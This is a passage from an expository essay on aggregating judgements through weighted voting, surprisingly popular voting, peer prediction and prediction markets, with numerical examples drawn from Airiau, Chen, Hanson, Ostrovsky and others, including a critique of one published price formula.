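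Partial abstention relies on voters to report their own reliability. They have to know it, and nothing stops a member who cares about the outcome from casting all 100 votes. Delegation at least draws on what people know about others, but a popular delegate can accumulate far more votes than their competence justifies. Strnad cites figures showing that in 17 of 21 decentralised organisations, fewer than ten token holders or delegates controlled more than half of the votes.

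### Surprisingly popular answers

None of these methods works well when most voters share a misconception, because the people who know better look unreliable. Surprisingly popular voting deals with this by asking each person for their own answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer. The organiser chooses the answer whose share of the votes is higher than the average prediction.

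*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the surprisingly popular method, introduced by Prelec and co-authors, with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly think it is. Suppose 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say "yes" when it isn't. Voters know both percentages but not which case is real, and they consider the two cases equally likely before consulting their memories. By Bayes' rule, somebody who thinks "yes" gives that answer a 0.6 probability of being correct and predicts that 78% of people will say "yes". Somebody who thinks "no" predicts 66%. The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73%, but only 60% actually say "yes". "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, and it is the correct answer.

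The method works because the average prediction always falls between the two percentages. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say "yes", more than the average prediction of 77%, so the organiser would choose "yes".

The organiser uses the predictions because the two percentages are unknown. An organiser who knew them could get the same result by weighting the votes. The formula for voters who recognise one answer better than the other gives a "yes" vote a weight of ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 and a "no" vote a weight of ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, so 40 votes for "no" easily outweigh 60 for "yes".

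In theory, the method finds the right answer with near certainty in a very large group if voters share the same prior beliefs, know how the evidence depends on the truth, and give an answer a higher probability when their own evidence supports it. Hosseini and colleagues tested a version for rankings with 720 online workers, who compared countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. Instead of exact percentages, the workers predicted only the most common answer or the order of the answers by popularity. Combining votes with predictions gave significantly better results than votes alone, even where the votes and the predictions were each no better than guesses. Each question received about 20 responses in each format, far fewer than the theory requires.

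A small faction can manipulate the method because false predictions carry no penalty. Suppose Philadelphia were the capital and 90 of 100 people would vote "yes". If 11 of them instead vote "no" and predict that everybody will vote "yes", the vote for "yes" falls to 79% while the average prediction rises to 79.2%, so "no" wins with 21 votes. Under simple majority, the faction would need 41 defectors.

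### Paying for honesty without an answer key

The scoring rules described earlier can penalise such lies only if the organiser knows the right answer. Peer prediction instead pays voters according to other voters' reports. Suppose two voters each have a competence of 0.8, and the organiser knows this. A voter whose signal favours A believes the other voter's signal does too with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The organiser therefore treats a vote for A as a forecast that the other voter will choose A with probability 0.68, and pays the quadratic score for that forecast. If the other voter is honest, an honest vote earns 0.782 on average and a false one earns 0.653.

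Honesty is an equilibrium, but not the only one. If both voters always choose A without looking at any evidence, each earns 0.898 every time. That is more than honest voters earn, and the organiser learns nothing from the votes.

In this version the organiser also needs to know the competences, which are the figures being sought. Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum asks voters for their predictions directly, so voters must have the same prior beliefs but the organiser does not need to know them. Goel, Reeves and Pennock (2009), in *Collective Revelation*, point out that such schemes implicitly assume that everyone has the same amount of evidence, and so provide no weights. Their mechanism asks each person how far new evidence would change their mind, which reveals how much evidence they already have.

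Suppose a firm wants to know whether more than half of a city's shops would accept its new payment card, and everyone initially considers all shares equally likely. One employee asked 18 shops, of which 14 said yes, and estimates the share at 0.75. Two others each asked two shops, were refused by both, and estimate the share at 0.25. The average of the three estimates is 0.42, which suggests dropping the card.

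The organiser now asks each employee for a revised estimate in case ten more shops were asked and five said yes. The first employee moves only from 0.75 to 0.667, while the others move from 0.25 to 0.429. If a is the first estimate and b the revised one, the number of shops that an employee has asked is

(10b − 5)/(a − b) − 2,

which gives 18 for the first employee and 2 for each of the others. The organiser can now pool the evidence. Altogether 14 of 22 shops said yes, so the best estimate is 15/24 = 0.625, and the firm should go ahead.

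To make honesty worthwhile, the organiser uses each employee's reports to predict the answers their colleagues got, and scores the prediction against the evidence that the colleagues' reports reveal. Goel et al. prove that honesty is an equilibrium with three or more people. The score must use at least two of the colleagues' observations, because scoring against a single yes-or-no observation can elicit someone's estimate but not how much evidence they have for it. With five or more people, the organiser can also make the payments add up to zero by comparing each person's score with scores that person cannot influence.

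The mechanism requires the organiser to know the prior beliefs that everybody shares. It also assumes that people care only about their average payment, can say accurately how they would react to hypothetical evidence, and have independent evidence. Goel and colleagues illustrate the need for independence with three coin tosses, of which Alice and Bob each see two. If both honestly report one head and one tail, nobody can tell whether there were one or two heads, because that depends on how the coin they both saw landed. Collusion also remains possible. Employees who agreed to report the same made-up large survey would predict one another's reports almost perfectly, and would earn more than honest colleagues whose samples differed by chance.

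## Replacing the vote with a market that clears once

With the methods described so far, the organiser estimates each voter's competence and turns the estimate into a weight. In the market that Airiau and colleagues analyse, the organiser never learns anyone's competence. The voters become traders with equal wealth. As in the voting model, a private signal gives a trader with competence q a belief b in A of either q or 1 − q. The traders buy contracts in a single round, all at the same price, and the group chooses A if a contract on A costs more than one half.

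A weighted majority vote would reach the same decision, with weights that depend on how much money traders with different beliefs are willing to stake.

### How the market sets its price

An operator sells equal numbers of two kinds of contract. One costs p and pays 1 if A is right, and the other costs 1 − p and pays 1 if B is right. Every pair brings in p + (1 − p) = 1 and pays out 1, so the operator breaks even.

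Traders who spend a total of S on A contracts receive S/p of them, and traders who spend a total of R on B contracts receive R/(1 − p). The market clears when these numbers are equal:

S/p = R/(1 − p), so p = S/(S + R).

The price of A is therefore A's share of all the money staked, much like the odds in a racetrack betting pool.

The amounts staked also depend on the price. In a competitive equilibrium, the market clears at a price where every trader has staked the amount they consider best. Traders take the price as given, ignoring their own effect on it. They also don't treat it as evidence of what others have seen, an assumption that the next section drops.

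The organiser's decision depends only on whether the equilibrium price is above one half. To find out, suppose the price were exactly one half. All traders would then back the alternative they think more likely, just as they would in a vote. If they put more money on A than on B, there would be too much demand for A contracts, and their price would have to rise. The rise would make A contracts less attractive and B contracts more attractive, so the market would clear somewhere above one half. If they put more money on B, the market would clear below one half.

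A trader's weight is therefore the amount they would stake at a price of one half. Airiau and colleagues prove separate theorems for three kinds of market, but the decision follows from this argument in all three.

### Traders who stake everything

The first kind of trader is risk-neutral and cares only about average wealth. A trader who starts with 1 and stakes s on A expects to end with

1 − s + s × b/p.

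If b is greater than p, every extra unit staked raises this figure, so the trader stakes everything on A. If b is less than p, the trader stakes everything on B. At a price of one half, everyone stakes 1 on the alternative they would vote for, and the market makes the same decision as simple majority.

Airiau and colleagues illustrate this with five traders whose competences are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The first and last see signals for A and the others see signals for B, so their beliefs in A are 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Two traders stake everything on A and three on B, so the price of A is 2/5 = 0.40 and the group chooses B. By Bayes' rule, however, the odds in favour of A are (9 × 1.5) ÷ (2.33 × 1.5 × 1.5) = 2.57 to 1, a probability of 0.72.

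The market loses this information because a risk-neutral trader with a belief of 0.6 stakes as much as one with a belief of 0.9. One advantage is that theorems about simple majority, such as extensions of Condorcet's jury theorem to unequal competences, also apply to this market.

### Kelly bettors and the mean belief

A trader who stakes everything on each of ten bets in a row, with a 60% chance of winning each one, has a 0.6% chance of having any money left. A Kelly bettor avoids ruin by choosing the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) note in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that, over a long series of bets, such a bettor almost certainly ends up richer than an otherwise identical trader who follows another rule.

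A winning stake of s on A earns a profit of s(1 − p)/p, so a Kelly bettor chooses s to maximise

b × ln(1 + s(1 − p)/p) + (1 − b) × ln(1 − s).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = (b − p)/(1 − p).

If b is below p, the trader instead stakes (p − b)/p on B. At a price of one half, a trader with competence q stakes 2q − 1 on their preferred alternative. This is the linear weight, so a market of Kelly bettors makes the same decision as weighted majority voting with linear weights.

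The price is the average of the traders' beliefs. One contract of each kind costs 1 in total and always pays 1, so holding a pair is the same as holding cash. Airiau and colleagues prove that a Kelly bettor therefore does as well by staking all their wealth, with a share b on A and 1 − b on B, as by keeping some in cash. Either way, they end up with b/p if A is right and (1 − b)/(1 − p) if B is right. If everyone splits their wealth like this, the price, which is A's share of the money, is the sum of the beliefs divided by the number of traders.

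The table shows both markets for the five traders.

| Competence | Signal | Belief in A | Risk-neutral stake (price 0.40) | Kelly stake (price 0.52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | 0.9 | 1 on A | 0.792 on A |
| 0.7 | B | 0.3 | 1 on B | 0.423 on B |
| 0.6 | B | 0.4 | 1 on B | 0.231 on B |
| 0.6 | B | 0.4 | 1 on B | 0.231 on B |
| 0.6 | A | 0.6 | 1 on A | 0.167 on A |
| Total on A | | | 2 | 0.958 |
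| Total on B | | | 3 | 0.885 |

The price is the mean belief, 2.6/5 = 0.52, so the group now chooses A. This is well below 0.72, the probability of A given all five signals. An average of beliefs can never be more extreme than the most confident trader's belief, but several independent signals for the same alternative should make the group more certain than any of its members. An organiser can use this price to choose between A and B, but should not read it as the probability that A is right.

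The organiser also cannot count buyers as if they were voters. If all five signals pointed to A, an A contract would cost 0.68. The three traders with a belief of 0.6 in A would vote for A but buy B contracts, because they give B a probability of 0.40 and a B contract costs 0.32.

Many real bettors stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, such as half, to reduce their risk. A formula in Beygelzimer and colleagues' article implies that the price is still the mean belief if all traders have equal wealth and use the same fraction. Their basic result also covers traders with unequal wealth, whose beliefs count in proportion to their wealth. A later section covers the problems this weighting causes.

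### What linear weights cost

Linear weights rise more slowly than log-odds weights when competence is high. A voter with competence 0.9 counts four times as much as one with competence 0.6 under linear weights, but 5.4 times as much under log-odds weights.

The five traders' linear weights are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first trader is outvoted only when the other four all disagree. The group is therefore right with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4³) + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6³ = 0.898. Under log-odds weights, the first trader's weight is 2.197 and the other four's total is 2.064, so the group always follows the first trader and its accuracy is 0.900.

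Airiau and colleagues' second example has four traders with competences 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and only the first sees a signal for A. The mean belief is exactly 0.50, so the Kelly market is tied. Log-odds weights favour A by 1.386 to 1.216. With risk-neutral traders, the price is 0.40, so the market chooses B. The next table gives the accuracy of each rule over all possible signals, with a coin flip to break ties.

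| Competences | Simple majority (risk-neutral traders) | Linear weights (Kelly bettors) | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.816 | 0.898 | 0.900 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.720 | 0.796 | 0.800 |

In both groups, linear weights provide nearly all the benefit of the best weights. The two weightings give different answers only when one strong trader disagrees with everyone else, and the evidence is then almost balanced. In the first group, such a split occurs 3.2% of the time, and the strong trader is right in only 53% of those cases.

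Linear weights do worse when one trader is almost infallible. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that the loss never exceeds 1/16, and they give an example that comes arbitrarily close to it. One voter is always right, and two others have competences just above 0.75. The linear weights are 1 for the first voter and slightly more than 0.5 for each of the others, so the two can overrule the first together. They are both wrong with probability just under 0.25² = 1/16. The loss is greatest just above 0.75 because the two could not outvote the first voter with lower competences, and would be wrong together less often with higher ones.

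In a Kelly market, this happens because traders cannot stake more than they have, which limits how far any one of them can move the price. The infallible trader stakes everything on A at any price below 1, but if the other two both see signals for B, the mean belief is just under (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.50, and the group chooses B. If the conjecture is true, an organiser who uses a Kelly market instead of the best possible rule loses at most about six correct decisions in a hundred. Berend and Kontorovich support the conjecture with numerical searches and an informal argument, but they have no proof.

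### A tax that produces log-odds weights

To remove even this loss, Airiau and colleagues propose taxing the winnings of Kelly bettors. Without a tax, a winning stake of s on A earns s × (1 − p)/p. With the tax, it earns

[(1 − e^(−ks))/k] × (1 − p)/p,

where the organiser chooses k. When k is close to zero, there is almost no tax. When k is large, each extra unit staked adds less to the winnings than the one before, and the factor in square brackets can never exceed 1/k.

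(Airiau and colleagues' printed utility function applies the tax to a winner's entire wealth, including money they never staked. With a large k, nobody short of certainty would then bet at all. Their proof taxes only the winnings, and the result depends on this.)

Large stakes bear the heaviest tax, yet the tax increases the relative influence of the most confident traders. Without it, what holds these traders back is the fear of losing most of their wealth. Under a heavy tax, everyone stakes so little that a loss would hardly affect them. They then keep adding to their stake until the last unit's expected after-tax profit equals its expected loss:

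b × e^(−ks) × (1 − p)/p = 1 − b.

Solving for the stake gives

s = (1/k) × [ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(p/(1 − p))].

At a price of one half, the second logarithm is zero, so a trader with competence q stakes ln(q/(1 − q))/k, the log-odds weight divided by the same k for everyone. This formula becomes exact only as k grows without limit, but it can be close enough under a moderate tax. The table shows the five traders' stakes at a price of one half for various values of k.

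| k | Stake at q = 0.9 | Stake at q = 0.7 | Stake at q = 0.6 | Total for the four weaker traders | Ratio of 0.9 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tax) | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.287 | 0.137 | 0.698 | 4.92 |
| 2 | 0.552 | 0.219 | 0.103 | 0.529 | 5.34 |
| 10 | 0.190 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.175 | 5.57 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 5.44 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.42 |

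Once k exceeds about 1.34, the best trader stakes more than the other four combined, and the market makes the best decision for every pattern of signals. Other groups may need a heavier tax, but mostly for decisions where the two alternatives are almost equally likely to be right, so choosing the less likely one reduces accuracy only slightly.

A very heavy tax removes the incentive to trade. Suppose each trader has $100 and k is 100. At a price of one half, the best trader stakes $2.17 and expects to gain 58 cents, while a trader with competence 0.6 stakes 40 cents and expects to gain 4 cents. If they win, the tax takes 59% of the best trader's winnings and about 18% of the weaker trader's. Few people would study a question carefully for 4 cents. This problem does not arise in the theorem, which takes the traders' signals as given, but an organiser who needs people to gather evidence would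 have to keep k small. The untaxed market was already within 0.002 of the best accuracy for the five traders, so in this case the organiser could leave out the tax.

### An error in the price formula

Airiau and colleagues also give a formula for the price in the taxed market, in which its log-odds are the average of the traders' log-odds. The derivation appears to contain an error. If L is a trader's log-odds and ℓ is the log-odds of the price, the market clears when

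[sum of (L − ℓ) over buyers of A] ÷ p = [sum of (ℓ − L) over buyers of B] ÷ (1 − p).

The next step of the proof drops the divisions by p and 1 − p, as does the 2023 workshop version by Airiau and colleagues. These divisions cancel in the untaxed Kelly market because one side's stakes already contain a division by 1 − p and the other side's a division by p. The taxed stakes contain neither division, so the same cancellation does not occur.

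For the five traders, the averaged formula gives a price of 0.547 under an extremely heavy tax, but the market clears at 0.533. The theorem about the group's decision still holds, because at a price of one half both sides' totals are divided by the same number. The side with the larger total log-odds therefore has more money behind it, and the equilibrium price falls on that side of one half.

The error would matter to an organiser who wanted a probability as well as a decision. If the averaged formula were right, the organiser could multiply the log-odds of the price by the number of traders to get the total log-odds, which correspond to the correct probability of 0.72. With the actual price, this calculation gives 0.66.

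Traders with exponential utility, who value a final wealth of x at −e^(−x), do produce the averaged price, without any tax. Storkey (2011) analyses them in *Machine Learning Markets*. The difference between such a trader's log-odds and the price's log-odds determines the number of contracts they buy, rather than the amount of money they stake. Purchases and sales must balance, so the log-odds of the price are exactly the average of the traders' log-odds. The group's decision then matches log-odds weighting, and the stakes do not shrink to zero.

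The drawback is that these traders must be able to go into debt. In the five-trader example, the first would buy about 2.01 contracts at 0.547 each, for a total of 1.10, more than their starting wealth of 1. Storkey's exponential traders ignore their wealth when deciding how much to buy, whereas a Kelly bettor's wealth limits every stake. The same signals can therefore lead to simple majority, linear weights or log-odds weights, depending on the traders' attitudes to risk, which an organiser cannot choose the way they can choose a tax.

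### What traders still need to know

The organiser does not need to know the traders' competences, but each trader still needs to know how reliable their own signal is. A trader who has seen a signal for A cannot choose between a stake of 0.2 and one of 0.8 without knowing whether their competence is 0.6 or 0.9. Overconfident traders stake too much, and a later section examines how this affects the price.

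The market gives traders a reason not to exaggerate what they know. A Kelly bettor who stakes as if their belief were r ends up with r/p if A is right and (1 − r)/(1 − p) if B is right. The logarithm of their wealth is therefore ln(r) or ln(1 − r), minus an amount that depends only on the price. This is the logarithmic score from the section on asking voters, which is highest on average when r is the trader's true belief. If the price is one half, a Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.6 who stakes as if it were 0.95 is as badly off as if they had lost 41% of their wealth for certain.

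Airiau and colleagues similarly argue that it may be hard to get people to reveal their weights truthfully, whereas traders have a natural interest in good returns. They leave open whether this is an advantage in practice. In their 2023 abstract, they wrote that the results make it possible to run the best weighted votes through markets, but in the published 2024 version they say only that the results point to this possibility "in principle".

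In one application Strnad suggests, a block of AI agents would trade among themselves to approximate the best weights, and their decision would supplement a decentralised organisation's ordinary vote. He calls them "Condorcet AI agents" and describes the idea as an exercise in imagination. It depends partly on whether the agents could accurately estimate how good their own information is, as human traders must.

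### Four limitations

Airiau and colleagues list four limitations. The first is that their results depend on the usual assumptions of jury theorems, including independent signals, two alternatives and signals that are equally reliable whichever alternative is right. Traders must also consider A and B equally likely before they see their signals. Without this last assumption, the group can choose the less likely alternative. Suppose everyone starts with a probability of 0.8 for A, and three traders with competence 0.7 all see signals for B. Each still gives A a probability of 0.63, so the price is 0.63 and the group chooses A. But the three signals together reduce the probability of A to 0.24. Each trader's belief includes the same initial odds of 4 to 1, so the average in effect counts them three times. Sincere voters would make the same mistake. An organiser who knew the competences and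 saw the signals could count the initial odds once, as described in the first section.

The second limitation is that the market runs only once, whereas the main justification for Kelly betting is that it makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. Someone who will bet only once might reasonably stake more or less than Kelly betting recommends, and the price would then no longer be the mean belief.

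The third limitation is the assumption that traders take the price as given. This is plausible in a large market, but in a group of five, each trader's stake changes the price noticeably. In the Kelly example, if the first trader knows what the others have staked and takes this effect into account, their best stake is about 0.48 instead of 0.79, because a larger stake makes their own contracts more expensive. The price then falls from 0.52 to 0.42, and the group chooses B, although the best-informed member still gives A a probability of 0.9.

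This calculation assumes the other four do not react. If all five know one another's stakes and allow for their own effect on the price, the first trader stakes only about 0.25, but the others also hold back. In that equilibrium, the price is again about 0.52 and the group chooses A. Strategic trading therefore does not always change the decision, but the competitive theorems do not guarantee the outcome in a small group. Airiau and colleagues suggest studying other kinds of equilibrium for this reason.

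The fourth limitation is the assumption that all traders have the same attitude to risk. If attitudes differ, the market weights traders by their willingness to take risks as well as their competence. At a price of one half, a risk-neutral trader with competence 0.6 stakes their whole budget, while a Kelly bettor with competence 0.9 stakes 0.8 of theirs. If these two disagree, the group follows the less competent one. An organiser could correct for these differences, but would need to collect another private figure from every trader.

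## Markets that run over successive trades and successive questions

The traders in the previous section keep to their own beliefs whatever the price. If a market stays open while people trade, they can learn from its price. A trader with a weak signal for B who finds contracts on A selling at 0.80 has good reason to reconsider. Traders who learn from the price can combine their evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but they may conclude that they shouldn't trade.

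### Why rational traders may refuse to trade

Suppose two traders have competences of 0.9 and 0.6, and each knows the other's competence. The first has seen a signal for A and the second a signal for B, so their beliefs in A are 0.9 and 0.4. If the second sold the first a contract on A for 0.65, both would seem to gain.

But the second trader can work out that the first would pay 0.65 only after seeing a signal for A. The two signals together give odds of 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 to 1 for A, a probability of 0.857, so the second trader would expect to lose by selling at 0.65. At a higher price such as 0.88, the first trader can work out that only somebody with a signal for B would sell, so the first trader also arrives at 0.857 and refuses to buy. At exactly 0.857, neither expects to gain from trading.

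This is the no-trade theorem that Milgrom and Stokey proved in 1982, discussed in the section on asking voters. Chen and Pennock (2010) explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that each trader suspects any willing partner must know something the trader doesn't. The theorem applies to markets where one person's gain is another's loss. Beygelzimer and colleagues draw the same conclusion for Kelly bettors, who should stake nothing against rational opponents because the price is at least as informative as any trader's own belief.

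Besides differing beliefs and overconfidence, financial economists often explain trade by assuming that some "noise traders" buy and sell for unrelated reasons and lose money on average, so informed traders can profit from them. An organiser who doesn't want to depend on noise traders can supply the money instead.

### A market maker with a limited subsidy

The logarithmic market scoring rule is an automated market maker that loses money to informed traders, up to a limit the organiser fixes in advance. Hanson (2003), who invented it, points out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that market scoring rules work as ordinary scoring rules when few people take part and as market makers when many do. A trader therefore never has to wait for somebody to take the other side of a bet.

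The market maker always displays a price p for A, and anyone may change it to a new price r. Once people learn the answer, the trader who made the change receives

m × ln(r/p) if A is right, and m × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if B is right.

The organiser chooses m, and a negative amount means the trader pays the market maker. The formula is the logarithmic score of the new price minus that of the old one. Someone who trades only once can't affect the old price's score, so they maximise their expected payment by moving the price to their true belief, just as under an ordinary scoring rule.

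*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the organiser's total cost depends only on the first and last prices. Each trader in effect pays the score of the previous price and collects the score of their own, so the intermediate scores cancel out. If the price starts at 0.5, the organiser can lose at most m × ln 2, which is 69.3 when m = 100, however many people trade. An organiser who already gives A a probability of 0.8 minimises the expected cost by starting the price there. This reduces the largest expected cost to 50.0 but raises the worst possible loss to 160.9, which occurs if B is right and the traders become certain of it.

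In practice, the software usually sells contracts instead of asking for probabilities. If traders have bought x contracts on A and y on B, the total they have paid since the market opened is the increase in

m × ln(e^(x/m) + e^(y/m)).

The log-odds of the price are then (x − y)/m, so each contract on A raises them by 1/m. The larger m is, the more trading it takes to move the price. The choice of m also affects the subsidy, and Chen and Pennock call setting m "more art than science".

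### Each trade adds a log-odds weight

Suppose signals are conditionally independent and all earlier traders have traded honestly. The price is then the probability of A given all the signals behind the earlier trades. By Bayes' rule, the next trader multiplies the odds in the price by q/(1 − q) if their signal favours A, or divides by it if their signal favours B. The trade therefore moves the log-odds of the price up or down by that trader's log-odds weight.

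With m = 100, each trader buys a number of contracts equal to 100 times their weight. The table shows this for the five traders from the one-shot market, with a starting price of 0.50.

| Competence and signal | Contracts bought | New price | Profit if A is right | Profit if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, A | 219.7 on A | 0.90 | 58.8 | −160.9 |
| 0.7, B | 84.7 on B | 0.79 | −12.5 | 72.2 |
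| 0.6, B | 40.5 on B | 0.72 | −9.8 | 30.7 |
| 0.6, B | 40.5 on B | 0.63 | −13.1 | 27.4 |
| 0.6, A | 40.5 on A | 0.72 | 13.1 | −27.4 |
| Total | | | 36.5 | −58.0 |

The final price of 0.72 is the correct probability of A given all five signals. The one-shot Kelly market also chose A, but at a price of only 0.52. Here the organiser can use the price both as a probability and as a guide to the decision, and the decision matches weighted majority voting with log-odds weights for every pattern of signals.

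In this case the organiser pays out 36.5 if A is right and collects 58.0 if B is right. The market costs the organiser 41.8 on average over all possible signals. If the organiser instead paid all five traders separately by the same rule, each starting from 0.5, the average cost would be 51.1, because the organiser would pay for some information twice.

The sequential market also handles prior odds correctly. When everyone initially gave A a probability of 0.8 and three traders with competences of 0.7 saw signals for B, the one-shot market produced the wrong answer, A. If the organiser starts the sequential market at 0.8, the three trades move the price to 0.63, 0.42 and finally 0.24, the correct probability for A.

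This works only if traders treat the price as evidence. If each of the five in the table set the price from their own signal alone, the last trader would leave it at 0.60 whatever the other four had seen. Traders don't need to know how competent the earlier traders were, as long as those traders were honest, because the price already reflects the strength of their evidence.

The order of honest trades doesn't affect the final price, but it does affect how much each trader earns. A trader with a competence of 0.6 expects to earn 2.0 by trading first, but only 0.7 by trading right after the trader with a competence of 0.9. If the others wait for the best-informed trader to go first, they may have little reason to study the question.

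Exaggerating is expensive. Suppose the first trader has a competence of 0.6 and a signal for A. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.02m on average, or 2.0 with m = 100. Pushing it to 0.95 instead earns

m × [0.6 × ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.05/0.5)] = −0.54m,

an expected loss of 53.6. In an unpaid vote, the same exaggeration would have multiplied this person's weight by seven at no cost.

### When it pays to mislead other traders

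A person who can trade again later might first push the price the wrong way and then profit when others follow. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) prove in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that this doesn't pay when signals are conditionally independent. They start with a market in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have competences of 0.7 and m is 100. Bob trades only once, so he is honest, and Alice is honest on her second trade. The final price therefore reflects both signals whatever Alice does on her first trade, and together they expect to earn 15.17. Alice can increase her expected earnings only by reducing Bob's.

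If Alice trades honestly at once, she expects 8.23 and Bob expects 6.94. If she leaves the price at 0.5 until her second turn, she expects 6.94 and Bob expects 8.23. Her signal partly predicts his, so whoever trades first collects the payment for the information the two signals share. Bluffing is even worse for her. If she sees a signal for A but moves the price to 0.3, and Bob believes her, she loses 25.66 on her first trade and gains 28.73 on her second, for a total of 3.06.

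Chen and colleagues extend this result to any number of traders and trades. If every signal is informative and different signals lead to different beliefs, honest trading at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium in a market with a fixed number of trades. If trading can continue indefinitely, it is the only equilibrium in which the price reflects all the information after a finite number of trades.

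All these proofs assume that the joint distribution of the truth and the signals is common knowledge. In the voting model, this means that traders know one another's competences, know that the others know them, and so on. The organiser still doesn't need to know the competences, but most real groups lack this common knowledge. Common knowledge also limits the damage exaggeration can do. Suppose a trader whom everyone knows to have a competence of 0.6 pushes the price to 0.95. In the equilibrium that Chen and colleagues construct, the next trader treats this as an honest 0.6. If the next trader has a competence of 0.7 and a signal for B, they move the price to 0.39. A trader who didn't know the first one's competence and took 0.95 at face value would move it only to 0.89.

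Honest trading is no longer an equilibrium when traders' signals are independent before anyone knows the answer and the answer depends on all of them together. Chen and colleagues use coin tosses as an example, but the same structure arises when a project will finish on time only if two teams both meet their deadlines. Alice knows whether her team will be on time, Bob knows whether his will, and each team independently has a one-half chance of being on time. A contract that pays if the project is on time therefore starts at 0.25.

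Suppose Alice's team will be late. She could honestly move the price to 0 and earn 28.8, or she could move it to 0.5, as if her team were on time, and lose 40.5. If Bob believes her and his own team is on time, he will raise the price to 1. Alice can then move it to 0 and make an unlimited profit, because under the logarithmic score there is no limit to the loss from being certain and wrong.

Bob would anticipate this. Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium for the case where Alice must either trade honestly or act as if her team were on time. With these odds, she trades honestly two thirds of the time and otherwise acts as if her team were on time, whatever she knows. If Bob's team is on time, he raises a price of 0.5 only to 0.75, and Alice earns 28.8 on average. She would earn 34.7 if she could leave the price alone and let Bob trade first. The two pieces of information are worth more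 together than separately, so trading last is more profitable.

Gao, Zhang and Chen prove in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* that traders delay in every equilibrium of a market with a fixed number of trades, if signals are independent in this way and each signal always affects the combined probability. Each trader reveals their information only after everyone whose last turn comes earlier has finished trading. The price may therefore be uninformative for most of the time the market is open. But everyone is honest on their last turn, so an organiser who waits for the closing price still gets all the information.

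If trading has no fixed end, no trader has a last turn at which they must be honest, and no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information after a finite number of trades. Chen and colleagues suggest multiplying the payments for later trades by a discount factor, so that waiting costs money. For two traders, they prove that the price then approaches the fully informed probability at an exponential rate.

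Voters who share a newspaper belong to neither group, because their signals are dependent whether or not one knows the right answer. Gao and colleagues study a case with two traders in which Alice's signal has only two possible values. They find that Alice's first trade in any equilibrium must be honest, uninformative or a particular random mixture of honesty and bluffing, but they don't prove that an equilibrium always exists. They also report that Jian and Sami's laboratory experiment confirmed the predictions of Chen and colleagues when participants knew the order of trading in advance.

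### Prices that get stuck

Even honest traders can fail to combine what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the flip of a different fair coin, and a contract pays 1 if the coins match. Together they know whether it will pay, but each alone values it at 0.5 whatever their own coin shows, so the price never moves.

In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) identifies which contracts avoid this problem. A contract is non-separable if, under some starting beliefs, every trader expects the same value v whatever they have seen, even though the contract might be worth something else. Otherwise, it is separable. Ostrovsky proves that in markets with infinitely many rounds of trading before a deadline, including those that use market scoring rules, the price of a separable contract converges to its value given everyone's pooled information. This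 holds in every equilibrium, however traders try to mislead one another and however their signals are correlated. For any non-separable contract, there are starting beliefs and an equilibrium for which the price doesn't converge to that value.

Ostrovsky's proof uses a hypothetical outsider who sees only the prices. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle, because Bayesian beliefs cannot keep changing substantially forever. If they settled while the contract's value was still uncertain, separability would guarantee that some trader could make a worthwhile profit in every late round by correcting the price. Never taking that profit would be against the trader's interest, so this couldn't be an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists, and he leaves that question open for the undiscounted scoring-rule market.

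One of Ostrovsky's corollaries covers the voting model. A contract is separable if its value is an increasing function of a sum with one term for each trader's signal. When voters are independent, the pooled probability of A is an increasing function of the sum of their log-odds weights, counted as positive for A votes and negative for B votes.

This guarantee can fail when voters are dependent. In the first section's committee of three, one member was certain to be wrong and the other two were each right with probability 0.9. The pooled probability of A is 0 if all three signals favour A, 0.82 if two do, 0.18 if one does and 1 if none do, so it doesn't rise steadily with the number of signals for A. If unanimous signals were more common, each member could believe 0.5 whatever they saw, and the price would stay there. With the original probabilities, honest trades in turn still reveal all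 the signals.

An organiser who doesn't know how information is spread among the traders can't check whether a contract is separable. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2025) shows that only three kinds of contract are separable for every possible distribution of information: those that always pay the same amount, those that pay one amount in a single state and another amount in all the rest, and those with one highest-paying state, one lowest-paying state and the same payment everywhere else. A "state" is a complete description of everything the traders know between them. A contract on an ordinary yes-or-no question usually pays 1 in many states and 0 in many others, so it usually isn't one of these three kinds.

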